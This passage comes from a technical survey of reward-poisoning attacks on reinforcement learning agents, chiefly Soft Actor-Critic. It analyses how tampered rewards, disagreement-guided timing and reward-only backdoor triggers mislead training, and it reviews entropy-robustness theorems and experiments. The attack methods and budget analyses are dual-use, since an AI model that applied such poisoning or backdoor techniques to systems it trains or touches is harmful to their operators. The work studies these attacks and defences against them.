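The constant-shift argument fails when episodes can terminate, because a policy can then affect how many altered rewards it collects. Lowering each reward by c over N remaining steps reduces the discounted return by c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). At c = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, the reduction is about 14 over ten steps and almost 150 over a thousand.

Suppose the leg has two gaits. The safe one earns 1 per step and never falls. The fast one earns 1.8 per step but ends the episode with a fall after 50 steps. With true rewards, the safe gait is worth 100 and the fast one 71. If the attacker lowers every reward by 0.5, the safe gait is worth 50 and the fast one 51, so the best policy changes even though the attacker hasn't singled out any state or action. If every reward falls by 2, each step earns −1 with the safe gait and −0.2 with the fast one, and the best policy is to fall immediately.

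Raising rewards, by contrast, favours long episodes. SAC's entropy bonus did this in the five-position task described earlier, where wandering gave a higher return than reaching the goal. A false bonus of the same size would have had the same effect.

Xu and colleagues identify two cases in which randomly timed changes are harmless on average. One is when all policies produce episodes of the same length. The other is when the attack rewards what is already best, for example by adding reward in a task where longer episodes always mean better performance. In other cases, a randomly timed attack can work, but it requires a large budget. To lower the average reward by 0.5 while altering 1% of steps, the attacker has to subtract 50 at each altered step.

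The recorded end flag matters here, not the reset itself. Wan and colleagues treated a fall as an ordinary transition to a starting state, with a penalty, so rewards after the reset still counted and the constant-shift argument held. Code that wrongly sets the flag at a time limit does the reverse, adding endings that the task doesn't have.

### How large the change has to be

If each reward changes by at most Δ, each value can move by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. Zhang and colleagues prove this for tabular Q-learning, even when the attacker adapts. Suppose the best action in every state is worth at least 1 more than any other. The attacker can lower that action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise another's by the same amount, so the best action still ranks first if Δ is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, this safety threshold is only 0.005.

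They also prove an upper threshold: any Δ above (1 + γ)/2, or 0.995, is enough to impose the attacker's chosen action if that action is worth at most 1 less than the best one in each targeted state. Between 0.005 and 0.995, the outcome depends on the task. The lower threshold is almost useless for continuous torques, because the best torque is barely better than its neighbours. But changing the torque from 3.0 to 3.1 newton-metres does little harm, so a missing guarantee doesn't imply a large loss.

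The attacks that alter rewards least leave the desired action's reward alone and penalize the other actions. Once the agent has learned the desired policy, it rarely takes a penalized action, so the attacker has almost nothing left to alter. This can fail if rewards have a floor. Suppose they must lie between 0 and 1 and the desired torque truly earns 0. Lowering the rewards for all other torques to 0 only makes them equal, and an attacker who raises the reward for the desired torque must do so every time the leg uses it. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that altering rewards alone cannot guarantee success when rewards are bounded. When rewards are unbounded, it succeeds against any efficient learner, and the total amount of alteration grows only with the square root of the training time.

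Some tasks are hard to attack with little tampering for a different reason. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, so that changing the reward for one action can force changes for others with similar features. They use a convex optimisation problem to test exactly whether a chosen policy can be made to look best without altering the rewards it earns. If it can't, the tampering needed for an attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no defences. The proof doesn't carry over to SAC's networks, but the test's predictions matched their experiments on linear approximations of standard tasks.

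### What happens to the temperature

With a fixed temperature α, an attacker can damage SAC without changing which action is best. Dividing every reward by ten acts like multiplying α by ten. In the earlier example with action values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, this would raise the chance of choosing the worst action at α = 0.1 from about 0.003% to 16%. Scaling the rewards up would reduce exploration instead. Subtracting a constant from every reward has neither effect in a task without termination, because the policy depends on the differences between action values, not on their level.

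Automatic tuning of α mostly corrects for a change in reward scale, but not immediately. With the usual learning rate, a tenfold fall in α takes about 7,700 updates, and the policy is too random in the meantime. An attacker who switches between large and small rewards faster than that could keep α mismatched to the current reward scale.

Tuning the temperature α cannot restore the right action, because it changes how random the policy is, not which torques it favours. If false rewards make the estimated value of a torque of −3 newton-metres 1.5 higher than that of a torque of 3, the policy favours −3 at every temperature. Tuning can also spread the effects of a local attack. Large penalties in a few states create steep differences between action values there, which makes the policy more predictable in those states. If this pulls the average entropy below its target, α rises for all states,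 and the leg acts more randomly even where every stored reward is true.

Normalising rewards similarly lets poisoned data affect clean data. In the attack by Tashman and Cherkaoui, the attacker subtracts from rewards before the agent normalises them. If the agent divides rewards by their running standard deviation, scattered penalties usually increase that deviation and shrink the differences between true rewards. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker subtracts 1.5 from a random eighth of them. The standard deviation rises to about 1.12, and every true difference shrinks by about 10%. At a fixed α, this makes the policy slightly more random in every state, including those where the attacker changed nothing.

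## Whether entropy protects against altered rewards

A policy that varies its actions is harder to exploit than one that always does the same thing, as in rock-paper-scissors. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) formalised this intuition in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* by proving that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. If that set included the false rewards an attacker might use, SAC would have some built-in protection against poisoning.

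### The theorem and its proof in one state

The theorem describes a game. The agent picks a policy π, and then an adversary picks the reward function that will score it. In the 2019 version, where α = 1, the adversary can pick any function of the form

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a|s)

where q is any policy. For every π, the lowest return the adversary can achieve equals the expected reward plus the entropy of π.

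Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, define the set by a limit on how far rewards can fall. For a single state and a general temperature α, the limit is

α log Σ exp( (r(a) − r̃(a))/α ) ≤ c

The sum runs over the actions, and c is the adversary's budget. Because of the exponential, large cuts to an action's reward use up the budget quickly, while raising the rewards of other actions frees some of it. With many states, the limit applies to the average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can change rewards more in some states than in others.

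The worst reward in one state follows from a short argument. Write Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) for the cut to action a, and let q(a) be exp(Δ(a)/α) divided by the sum of these terms over all actions. Then q is a probability distribution, and the budget implies

Δ(a) ≤ α log q(a) + c

The adversary wants the largest average cut under π. The average of log q under π is highest when q equals π, because the KL divergence between them is never negative. The worst reward and the worst-case return are therefore

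r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a) − c

E[r̃] = E[r] + αH(π) − c

The adversary cuts the rewards of the actions the policy chooses most and raises those of the actions it rarely chooses. The budget c lowers every policy's worst-case reward by the same amount, so the policy that maximises reward plus weighted entropy also has the highest worst-case reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a similar result for a broader class of penalties on the policy.

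### Choosing a set that includes the original reward

The 2019 set corresponds to c = 0. With a finite list of actions, −log q is never negative, so the adversary can't lower any reward below its original value. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the best policy's worst-case return is 2.31, more than either action's original reward. The set doesn't include the original reward, and the 2021 paper accordingly says that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

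Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, fix this by measuring randomness relative to a uniform policy, which amounts to setting c = α log A when there are A actions. Leaving every reward unchanged then uses the whole budget, so the set is just large enough to include the original reward. The worst-case return becomes E[r] + α(H(π) − log A). Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula with an optional extra budget, which lowers the return further by a constant.

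Suppose the robot leg has four torques to choose from in some state, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and α = 0.2. Here are the worst cases for three policies:

| Policy | Original return | Largest loss | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best torque | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Boltzmann policy | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Evenly random | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The adversary can cut the reward for the deterministic policy's chosen torque by almost α ln 4, or 0.28, if it raises the other three rewards very high and uses its whole budget on that torque. It cannot lower the evenly random policy's expected reward, because the average cut over the four torques is never positive within the budget.

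The Boltzmann policy has the best worst case. The worst reward function against it cuts the best torque's reward by 0.19 and raises the worst one's by 0.81, so all four torques earn 0.81 and the policy has no reason to prefer any of them. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

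These figures are for one step. If the leg faced the same choice forever at γ = 0.99, the deterministic policy could lose up to about 28.

### Less protection at low temperatures

The theorem covers cuts of at most α ln 4 to the reward for a single torque. This limit is 1.39 at α = 1, 0.28 at α = 0.2 and 0.07 at α = 0.05, so protection weakens as α falls. The reward changes that were worst for the Boltzmann policy at α = 0.2 are outside the set the theorem covers at α = 0.05. At α = 0, the set includes only reward functions that are nowhere lower than the original.

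Eysenbach and Levine conclude the opposite in their 2021 appendix, that a higher temperature shrinks the set. This is because they use c = 0, where a higher α forces the adversary to raise rewards further. Brekelmans and colleagues correct this by including the original reward. However, a high temperature also makes the policy more random, so it collects less reward when nobody alters the rewards.

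For continuous torques scaled between −1 and 1, log A becomes log 2 per motor. At SAC's usual target entropy of −1 per motor, the largest loss is α(log 2 + 1) per motor, or about 2.0 per step for HalfCheetah's six motors at α = 0.2. A deterministic policy's loss has no limit, because the adversary can cut the reward as deeply as it likes in a tiny range around the chosen action. Such a reward function would be very contrived, but SAC usually takes its mean action during testing, so the policy people evaluate is often not the one the theorem describes. In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine pointed out that testing this way fits badly with the idea that random policies are worth learning.

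### What the theorem implies about poisoning

In the theorem, an agent trains on one reward and is then judged on another. Poisoning fits this description if the training reward is the poisoned one, r_p, and the judge uses the true one, r. The theorem therefore applies only if the true reward lies in the set around the poisoned reward. With the budget α log A, a sufficient condition is that the average of exp((r_p(a) − r(a))/α) over the actions is at most 1 in every state. In one state, every policy then satisfies

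E[r] ≥ E[r_p] + α(H(π) − log A)

This is a lower bound on the true return. It doesn't imply that the policy is close to the best one, or even that it prefers the right action.

The direction of the attack matters a great deal. The next table shows what happens to the Boltzmann policy in the four-torque example when an attacker changes one reward by 1.5, again at α = 0.2:

| Training rewards | Chance of the best torque | True return | Floor |
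|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 66% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Best torque lowered by 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Worst torque raised by 1.5 | 7% | 0.10 | none |

#### Lowering a good action's reward

When the attacker only lowers rewards, the true reward is always in the set, however large the cut, but this gives no real protection. The true reward is never below the poisoned one, so any policy's true return is at least its poisoned return, whether or not the policy is random. The entropy term in the floor only weakens this bound.

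The damage in the table is modest because the second-best torque is nearly as good as the best one. If the true rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, lowering the first by 1.5 would reduce the true return from 0.98 to 0.03. That is still above the floor of −0.05, so the theorem would hold even though the policy had lost almost all of its true return.

#### Raising a bad action's reward

If the attacker raises only one torque's reward, even by 0.01, the true reward falls outside the set. A larger budget would bring it back in but lower the floor. For the increase of 1.5 in the table, the extra budget needed is about 1.22, and the floor drops to 0.02. The true return is 0.10, so this floor is correct but nearly useless.

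The theorem is informative when the attacker raises some rewards slightly and lowers others. Suppose the attacker raises the reward for the worst torque by 0.2 and lowers the rewards for the other three by 0.2 each. The true reward is then in the set the theorem covers, and the Boltzmann policy earns a true return of 0.89, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.61. Without extra budget, the theorem cannot cover an increase of more than α ln 4, or 0.28, for any torque, and real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit.

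These calculations assume that the agent has learned the Boltzmann policy for the average poisoned reward. SAC's actual policy also depends on errors in its critics and on which actions it has tried, and the theorem does not limit either of these.

### Experiments with changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 experiment used ten randomly generated bandits, which are tasks with one state, each with five actions. They drew each action's average reward from a standard normal distribution and added noise to every reward the agent saw. They scored the policy by its return under the worst reward function in the theorem's set. The maximum-entropy learner converged to the best possible worst-case return.

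Fictitious play, an older method for two-player games, failed on the same bandits. It alternates between finding the best policy for the average of past reward functions and finding the worst reward function for the average of past policies. A version that was also given the rewards of actions it hadn't taken did about as well as the maximum-entropy learner, so the lack of that information explains much of the failure.

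In 2021, they moved to four simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. They trained SAC with α = 0.2 and five random seeds, and compared it with fictitious play and with SVG-0, an algorithm that learns a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus. SAC and SVG-0 both earned high ordinary returns, but only SAC did well on the worst-case reward.

The worst-case reward in this test was r − log π(a|s), whose average is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy. SAC trains on both terms, though with a different weight, while SVG-0 trains only on the first. The test therefore confirms that SAC keeps its policy random while earning reward. It doesn't show that SAC tolerates false rewards in its replay buffer, because SAC trained on the true rewards.

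In a test less closely tied to the objective, Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to reach the corner of an empty grid and then moved the goal to random positions. They tested each policy for 200 episodes, with 25 seeds, and gave each kind of entropy the largest weight that reduced the original performance by less than 5%. Policy entropy, the kind SAC uses, improved the success rate over training without entropy. Adding a bonus for visiting many different states improved it further, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

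A plausible reason is that policy entropy mostly adds variation along one main route, whereas state entropy encourages the agent to use several. The base algorithm was A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, so the test provides little evidence about SAC's critics or replay buffer. The reward was also changed only after training.

#### Training for a known list of rewards

Eysenbach and Levine also tried to protect a policy against a list of reward functions chosen in advance. Their method finds a cautious training reward whose robust set includes every function on the list, then computes the maximum-entropy policy for that reward. On ten bandit problems, each with five possible reward functions, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case return, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy trained on the lowest listed reward for each action.

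This method is closer to a usable defence than standard SAC, because the user chooses which changes to prepare for. But it requires a full specification of each possible reward function, which a user whose agent has learned from poisoned rewards usually doesn't have. The experiment also used only five actions and one state.

### Changes in dynamics

The evidence for robustness is better when the physical task changes and the rewards are not altered. Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle during testing. For comparison, they trained a policy using the same code but with almost no weight on entropy (α = 0.00001 instead of 0.01). The entropy-trained policy had learned many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle, while the nearly deterministic policy kept using one route and usually hit it.

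They found similar advantages in several other tests:

- **Moved puck.** They displaced the puck after 20 steps, in a random direction. All the policies did well without a disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with large displacements.
- **Moved hole.** In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time for small displacements. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and neither could handle more.
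- **Changed masses.** With a large α, SAC did at least as well as two algorithms designed for robustness, over five seeds. One reason for caution is that those algorithms were built on the older DDPG.

These tests isolate the effect of entropy better than the comparison with SVG-0 does, especially the obstacle test, where the code was otherwise the same. They also support the prediction that robustness requires a fairly large temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) similarly finds that entropy makes policies more robust to noise in their actions when the task has hard constraints. Its analysis replaces those constraints with sufficiently large penalties for failure.

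The theorem for changed dynamics is more limited than the one for rewards. It gives a lower bound on worst-case performance instead of an exact value, and it requires training on a different reward, with the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for unpredictable next states. The 2021 paper also shows that the policy's entropy gives a lower bound on the size of the set of covered dynamics, but the proof assumes discrete actions. SAC's usual entropy target is negative, so the same bound on the set's size would be uninformative for SAC.

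Ashlag and colleagues prove that entropy alone can never exactly capture worst-case performance under changed dynamics. If every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so any exact correction must be zero, but an entropy term generally isn't. They also prove that maximising entropy can make a policy's worst outcomes arbitrarily worse, because the entropy bonus doesn't depend on how much returns vary.

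In their experiments, the better type of entropy depended on the kind of change. When small obstacles were scattered over the grid, policy entropy helped and was slightly better than state entropy. State entropy was clearly better when a large wall blocked part of the grid, and it also did better when a wall blocked the puck in the pushing task. But estimating state entropy takes more data. With only four episodes per estimate, its advantage in the pushing task largely disappeared, although performance in the original task hardly changed.

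### Noisy observations

Noise in the observations leaves the task and the rewards unchanged, but the policy chooses its action for a state that the robot isn't in. SAC appears to handle this badly. The forum report on *ARCUS-H*, Zinebi's test suite for trained policies, gives collapse rates under observation noise of 92.5% for SAC and 61.0% for TD3, with the same environments and training budget for both. An earlier pilot gave 90.2% and 61.1%. The full evaluation covered 51 pairs of environments and algorithms, with ten seeds each.

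The suite combines five measures, including competence, consistency and changes in the randomness of actions, into one stability score. It records a collapse when this score crosses a threshold, which it sets for each run from the scores before the disturbance. The target false-alarm rate is 5%, and the actual rate is about 6.1%. A collapse therefore doesn't mean that the policy lost 92.5% of its reward, or even that it failed the task. Because the threshold depends on the policy's earlier scores, the same loss of performance may count as a collapse for one policy and not for another.

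The forum report attributes the difference to entropy maximisation and says that TD3 benefits from adding noise to its target actions. The comparison doesn't test either explanation, since SAC and TD3 differ in several ways and the report doesn't vary α. The report is also inconsistent, stating in one place that reward explains 3.7% of the variation in stability and giving an R² of 0.057, or 5.7%, in another. The associated preprint, *ARCUS-H* (2026), describes an earlier version with seven algorithms, nine environments and four kinds of disturbance. Its abstract doesn't compare SAC with TD3.

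*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) measures lost reward more directly. With Gaussian noise added to the observations, SAC fell to 30% of its noise-free performance on average. Two agents that learned simpler behaviour, MIRACLE and SPAC, lost a smaller share. SAC earned more than they did without noise and did about as well at the highest noise levels. These results confirm that SAC is sensitive to noisy observations, but they don't show that entropy is the reason.

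Neither study tests poisoning. The earlier version of *ARCUS-H* included a test that reversed the sign of every reward, but the policies had already finished training. In a discussion of *ARCUS-H*, its developer accepted that this can't affect the actions of a fixed policy, which takes only observations as input. Testing whether SAC resists false rewards requires putting them in the replay buffer while the critics are still learning.

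## Experiments with poisoned SAC agents

Two studies have given SAC false rewards during training. Xu and colleagues tested SAC and other algorithms on simulated robots. Tashman and Cherkaoui tested an attack built around SAC's twin critics on a simulated radio network. Both studies report serious damage from altering a minority of the rewards. Only the robot experiments compare SAC with another algorithm, and SAC held up somewhat better in them.

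### SAC and TD3 under the same attacks

Xu and colleagues trained agents for 600,000 steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, with ten runs for each setting. For each task they chose the two algorithms among SAC, TD3, DDPG and PPO that learned it best without an attack. On Hopper these were SAC and TD3.

The black-box attacker could alter only a limited number of rewards, but the changes could be large. On Hopper, the limit for a single reward was about six times what a very good policy earns per step.

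The attacker chose the steps in one of three ways:

- **Random timing.** It altered rewards at random steps, whatever the agent did.
- **Penalty for matching.** It generated a random policy before training and penalized the agent for actions close to that policy's.
- **Penalty for deviating.** It penalized actions far from the random policy's, so that the random policy looked good.

The score is the true return of the best policy the agent found at any point in training. This is a hard test for an attacker, because an agent that learned to hop and later forgot would still score well. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 on Hopper and TD3 scored 3,502. With an attack, the averages were:

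| Attack and agent | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing, SAC | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| Random timing, TD3 | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| Penalty for matching, SAC | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| Penalty for matching, TD3 | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| Penalty for deviating, SAC | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| Penalty for deviating, TD3 | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

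When the attacker penalized matching actions at up to 1% of steps, SAC lost 36% of its return and TD3 lost 95%. At 2%, neither agent learned to hop. SAC therefore seems to tolerate a somewhat larger attack than TD3 before collapsing. When the attacker instead penalized deviating actions, SAC lost 17% of its return at 2% and TD3 lost 57%.

Runs varied a lot in the middle of this range. Xu and colleagues report a spread of 1,134 for SAC at 1% under the penalty for matching. They call it a variance, but it is about the size expected of a standard deviation. Some SAC runs were probably almost unaffected while others failed. Such variation may also explain why both agents did better at 2% than at 1% under the penalty for deviating.

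No experiment tested why SAC did better. It may have done so because its stochastic policy keeps trying the penalized actions, so the attacker uses up its budget sooner and the agent receives true rewards for the rest of training. TD3's policy is deterministic apart from some added noise, so it may abandon those actions faster. But the attacker also generated its random policy with the other algorithm of the pair, so SAC and TD3 faced different penalties. Repeating the attack on SAC at several temperatures, with the same attacker policy each time, would help separate these explanations.

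#### Random timing and reversed rewards

Randomly timed reward changes leave the best policy unchanged when all episodes have the same length, as they do on HalfCheetah. Even so, changing the reward at 1% of steps cut DDPG's score there by 29%, from 9,341 to 6,622, and TD3's by 20%, from 9,610 to 7,694. The most likely cause is noise, since a few very large penalties make it harder to learn which actions are good. SAC lost only 4% on Hopper at the same rate, but that task may respond differently to the same noise.

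Xu and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of every reward until the budget ran out. With a budget of 1%, SAC scored 3,521 on Hopper, slightly more than without an attack, and TD3 lost about 10%. This is weak evidence about SAC's resistance to reversed rewards, because the attack uses up that budget in the first 6,000 steps. The team built its agents on the *Spinning Up* code, which by default picks the first 10,000 actions at random. With that default, the attack would have ended before the actor chose any actions.

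#### The evidence on PPO

PPO is also vulnerable. In a separate test on Swimmer, its reward per episode, averaged over all of training, was 30.1 without an attack. The average fell to 14.8 when the attacker penalized actions close to a random policy's, to 7.1 when it used a medium-quality policy instead, and to −2.2 when it used an expert policy. An attacker that already knows how to do the task can therefore do much more damage, because it can penalize the actions the task requires.

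These figures aren't a basis for ranking PPO against SAC, because they come from another task, with a different limit on the attacker, and average over all of training instead of taking the best policy. On the available numbers, SAC is vulnerable like the others, though less so than TD3 on Hopper.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

An attacker can also aim for a particular policy instead of a low return. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) penalized each action in proportion to its distance from the one the attacker wanted. Their main experiments trained TD3 on HalfCheetah and a variant of DQN on MountainCar. Over ten runs per setting, both agents learned to act much like the target policy, whether it was random, mediocre or expert.

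The agents mostly kept to the target actions even when the attacker ran out of budget during training. Xu and Singh's explanation, which SAC's update rules also suggest, is that an agent seldom tries penalized actions and so collects few true rewards for them.

A second attack on MountainCar, which raised the reward for the target action as well as lowering the others, did worse with the same total budget. It had to alter the reward at every step, so it used up its budget early, and from then on the true rewards for the target action conflicted with what the agent had learned. This supports the idea that lowering rewards uses less of an attacker's budget than raising them. Like SAC, TD3 uses a replay buffer and twin critics, but SAC's more random actor might return to the penalized actions sooner.

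### Attacking when the critics disagree

Tashman and Cherkaoui designed an attack specifically for SAC. Their agent controls a transmitter that shares a radio frequency with a licensed user and must keep its interference low. The direct path to the receiver is blocked, so the signal reflects off a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of 6 or 16 small elements. SAC sets the transmitter's power and each element's phase shift. Reflections that arrive in phase add up to a stronger signal at the receiver. The reward is the data rate.

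At each step, the attacker compares the two critics' estimates for the agent's current state and action. If the gap between them is large compared with recent steps, the attacker sometimes subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. Larger and more frequent penalties lowered the learning curves over ten random seeds. Without an attack, the agent achieved a much higher data rate with 16 elements than with 6, and the attack removed much of that advantage.

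#### Why disagreement might mark influential steps

Tashman and Cherkaoui argue that when the critics disagree widely about a state, they are uncertain about it and a false reward there has a large effect. SAC's critics do tend to disagree most where the replay buffer holds little data, and a false reward has more effect there because fewer true rewards dilute it. In the earlier example, nine true rewards diluted an error of 1.5 to 0.15, but a single true reward would dilute it only to 0.75.

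SAC uses the lower of its two critics' value estimates, which may add to the effect. This already discourages actions for which the estimates differ, and a false penalty would reinforce that.

This account is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The attacker compares the critics' current disagreement with their disagreement at recent steps, so it keeps attacking even after the critics agree closely, when the largest recent differences may be small. Tashman and Cherkaoui don't measure whether the false rewards at those steps changed the critics more than false rewards elsewhere would have.

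#### Periodic timing

One experiment compared the disagreement-guided attack with one that altered the reward at every other step. The guided attack did more damage, although its listed settings imply that it altered only about one step in eight. The exact share may have differed, because the threshold follows recent disagreement, so more steps exceed it while disagreement is rising. The guided attack still probably subtracted far less reward in total.

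This is the study's best evidence that the choice of steps matters, but the periodic attack is a weak baseline. On average, subtracting 1.5 at every second step is like lowering every reward by 0.75. In a task that never ends, like this one, that doesn't change the best policy. Almost any attack that depends on the state or action might do more damage.

The study has no randomly timed attack at one step in eight, which would have shown how much damage that many penalties do without the disagreement signal. Comparing the guided attack with another attack that depends on the agent's behaviour would have been even more informative. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite such attacks, published earlier by Xu and colleagues, but don't include them in the comparisons.

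#### Exploration-triggered timing

The other comparison used an earlier attack that alters rewards when the agent is exploring heavily. It did less damage than the guided attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute this to timing, since the agent explores most at the beginning of training and so the earlier attack has fewer chances to act. The guided attack continues throughout training.

That explanation involves persistence as much as disagreement. If the guided attack altered more rewards over the whole run, the extra penalties alone could account for the difference. The study doesn't report how many rewards either attack altered, so its results can't separate the effect of persistence from that of disagreement.

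#### What the curves plot

Tashman and Cherkaoui distinguish the true reward from the altered one in their equations, but they don't state which one the curves show. The text refers to the users' average data rate, which suggests the true reward, while a caption refers to average reward. If the curves show the altered reward, part of each drop is the amount the attacker subtracted and would appear even if the agent behaved as before.

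This uncertainty doesn't undermine the comparison with periodic timing. A penalty of 1.5 at one step in eight lowers the average altered reward by about 0.19, and at every second step by 0.75. Plotting altered rewards would have lowered the periodic attack's curve more, yet the guided attack still had the lower curve. The results for larger and more frequent penalties are less certain, because both changes lower the altered reward even if the agent's behavior stays the same. The study has no table of final scores from which to calculate the size of these effects.

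#### How far the result carries over

Tashman and Cherkaoui call the changes minor, but the penalties may be large compared with what the agent can gain by learning. The study doesn't specify the average power gain of the simulated channels. If it is 1, then with 6 elements and the listed power and noise levels, perfect phases would give a data rate of about 11.3 and random phases about 8.6. A penalty of 1.5 would be 13% of the best rate, but more than half of the 2.7 that the agent gains by choosing the phases well.

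The task also differs from robot control because, in the network as described, the agent's choices don't affect later channel conditions. The best action is therefore the one that gives the highest data rate now. For a robot, a false reward can also mislead the critics about earlier actions that led to the same state. This study can't measure how much damage that would add.

The listed discount factor is γ = 1.0 and the task has no end, so the critics' ordinary target has no finite solution unless reward and entropy average out to zero. Steady positive rewards would push the estimates up forever. Subtracting the average reward would prevent this, and the agent does normalise its rewards, but Tashman and Cherkaoui don't explain how. If the normalisation subtracts a running average, it also cancels much of the periodic attack's effect. Otherwise, the critics' disagreement may partly reflect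 value estimates that never settle.

The attacker needs to read both critics' outputs during training. Anyone with that access might be able to tamper with the replay buffer or the networks directly, so the attack is most relevant where someone can observe the critics but change only the reward. Tashman and Cherkaoui describe the attack as hard to detect, but they didn't test it against a detector.

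In a companion paper, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), the attacker instead reverses or shrinks the reward when the agent appears to be doing well, which makes good actions look harmful. This may mislead the agent more directly than attacking when its critics disagree, but the disagreement study doesn't compare the two.

### Hidden triggers

In a **backdoor** attack, a poisoned agent behaves normally until the attacker presents a particular input, called a trigger. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, installed backdoors by altering only the rewards in the training data. They trained agents with deep Q-learning to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole) and with PPO to control Hopper and Walker2D, but didn't train any with SAC.

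After training, the attacker activated the backdoor by changing one part of what the agent observed, such as the angle of the robot's head. Each result is an average of five repetitions. On Hopper, the trigger cut the return by 82%, while the return without the trigger was 2% below that of a clean agent. On Walker2D, the corresponding drops were 71% and 5%.

Those results come from a different attack strength for each robot. At the strength that gave the Hopper result, the poisoned Walker2D agent lost 26% of its return even without the trigger, which an operator might well notice. Across the strengths tested, this loss ranged from 2% to 23% on Hopper and from 4% to 26% on Walker2D. An attacker would need to tune the strength for each task to keep the backdoor hidden.

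Three simpler attacks also installed a backdoor in agents trained on CartPole. These agents scored at least 490 out of 500 without the trigger but only 7 to 16 with it. The new method did about as well with smaller reward changes in triggered states, which came to 1.64 on its measure of squared change, compared with 4.0 to 10.0 for the other attacks. It spreads small changes over many ordinary states instead of making large ones where the trigger appears.

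SAC's replay buffer could make such an attack easier, because SAC reuses each false reward for much longer than PPO does. But a backdoor has to make the agent reliably choose one bad action, and SAC's entropy term discourages this consistency during training. Neither effect has been measured.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

All these experiments measure the damage done by a given attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead start with the task and ask whether any attack could succeed if its total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

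Their theorem covers **linear Markov decision processes** (linear MDPs). In such a task, a list of features φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

The probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features. To find out whether an attacker can impose a target policy, the test looks for new weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible, under three conditions:

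1. In every state the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action.
2. The target action's own reward stays the same.
3. The new weights stay within a fixed size limit.

An attack that makes little total change to the rewards can succeed exactly when the largest possible ε is positive. The attacker then alters rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, which an efficient learner does less and less often. If ε can't be positive, even a standard algorithm with no defences resists such attacks.

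Suppose, for example, that the robot leg chooses once among torques of −3, 0 and 3, and that the reward is a straight-line function of torque. An attacker who wants a torque of 0 has to leave the reward for that torque unchanged, so they can only tilt the line around that point. Lowering one end raises the other, so 0 never becomes strictly best. An attacker who wants a torque of 3 can succeed, because tilting the line around that end can lower the rewards for both other torques.

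If the features also include the square of the torque, the attacker can turn the line into a curve that peaks at 0, which removes the protection. The resistance thus comes partly from how the agent generalises from one action to another. SAC's critics are neural networks that can learn such a peak, so an attack that fails against a linear learner might succeed against SAC on the same task.

#### Tests on learned features

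Most control tasks aren't linear in any known features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learned suitable features with CTRL, a method that uses SAC to gather experience and learn a linear description of the task. They then poisoned LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB, two algorithms that explore by favouring uncertain actions, but did not attack SAC itself.

The attackers tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, send MountainCar up the wrong hill and hold a pendulum out sideways. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, they tried to keep the agent away from its goal. For each task, the team attacked 100 learned descriptions that the test had labelled vulnerable and 100 that it had labelled robust, for up to 20,000 episodes each:

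| Task | Attack succeeded when the test predicted success | Attack failed when the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test is a good predictor, though attacks still succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases it had labelled robust. Some such errors are expected, because the theorem rules out attacks that make only small changes to the rewards only when the features describe the task exactly.

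The same task appears in both columns because CTRL learns different features each time. The team stopped CTRL's training early to obtain both vulnerable and robust descriptions of one task. The results therefore don't show whether HalfCheetah, for example, is itself vulnerable or robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that their test predicts attack success in the original environments, but they note that a description's robustness may not carry over to the task it approximates.

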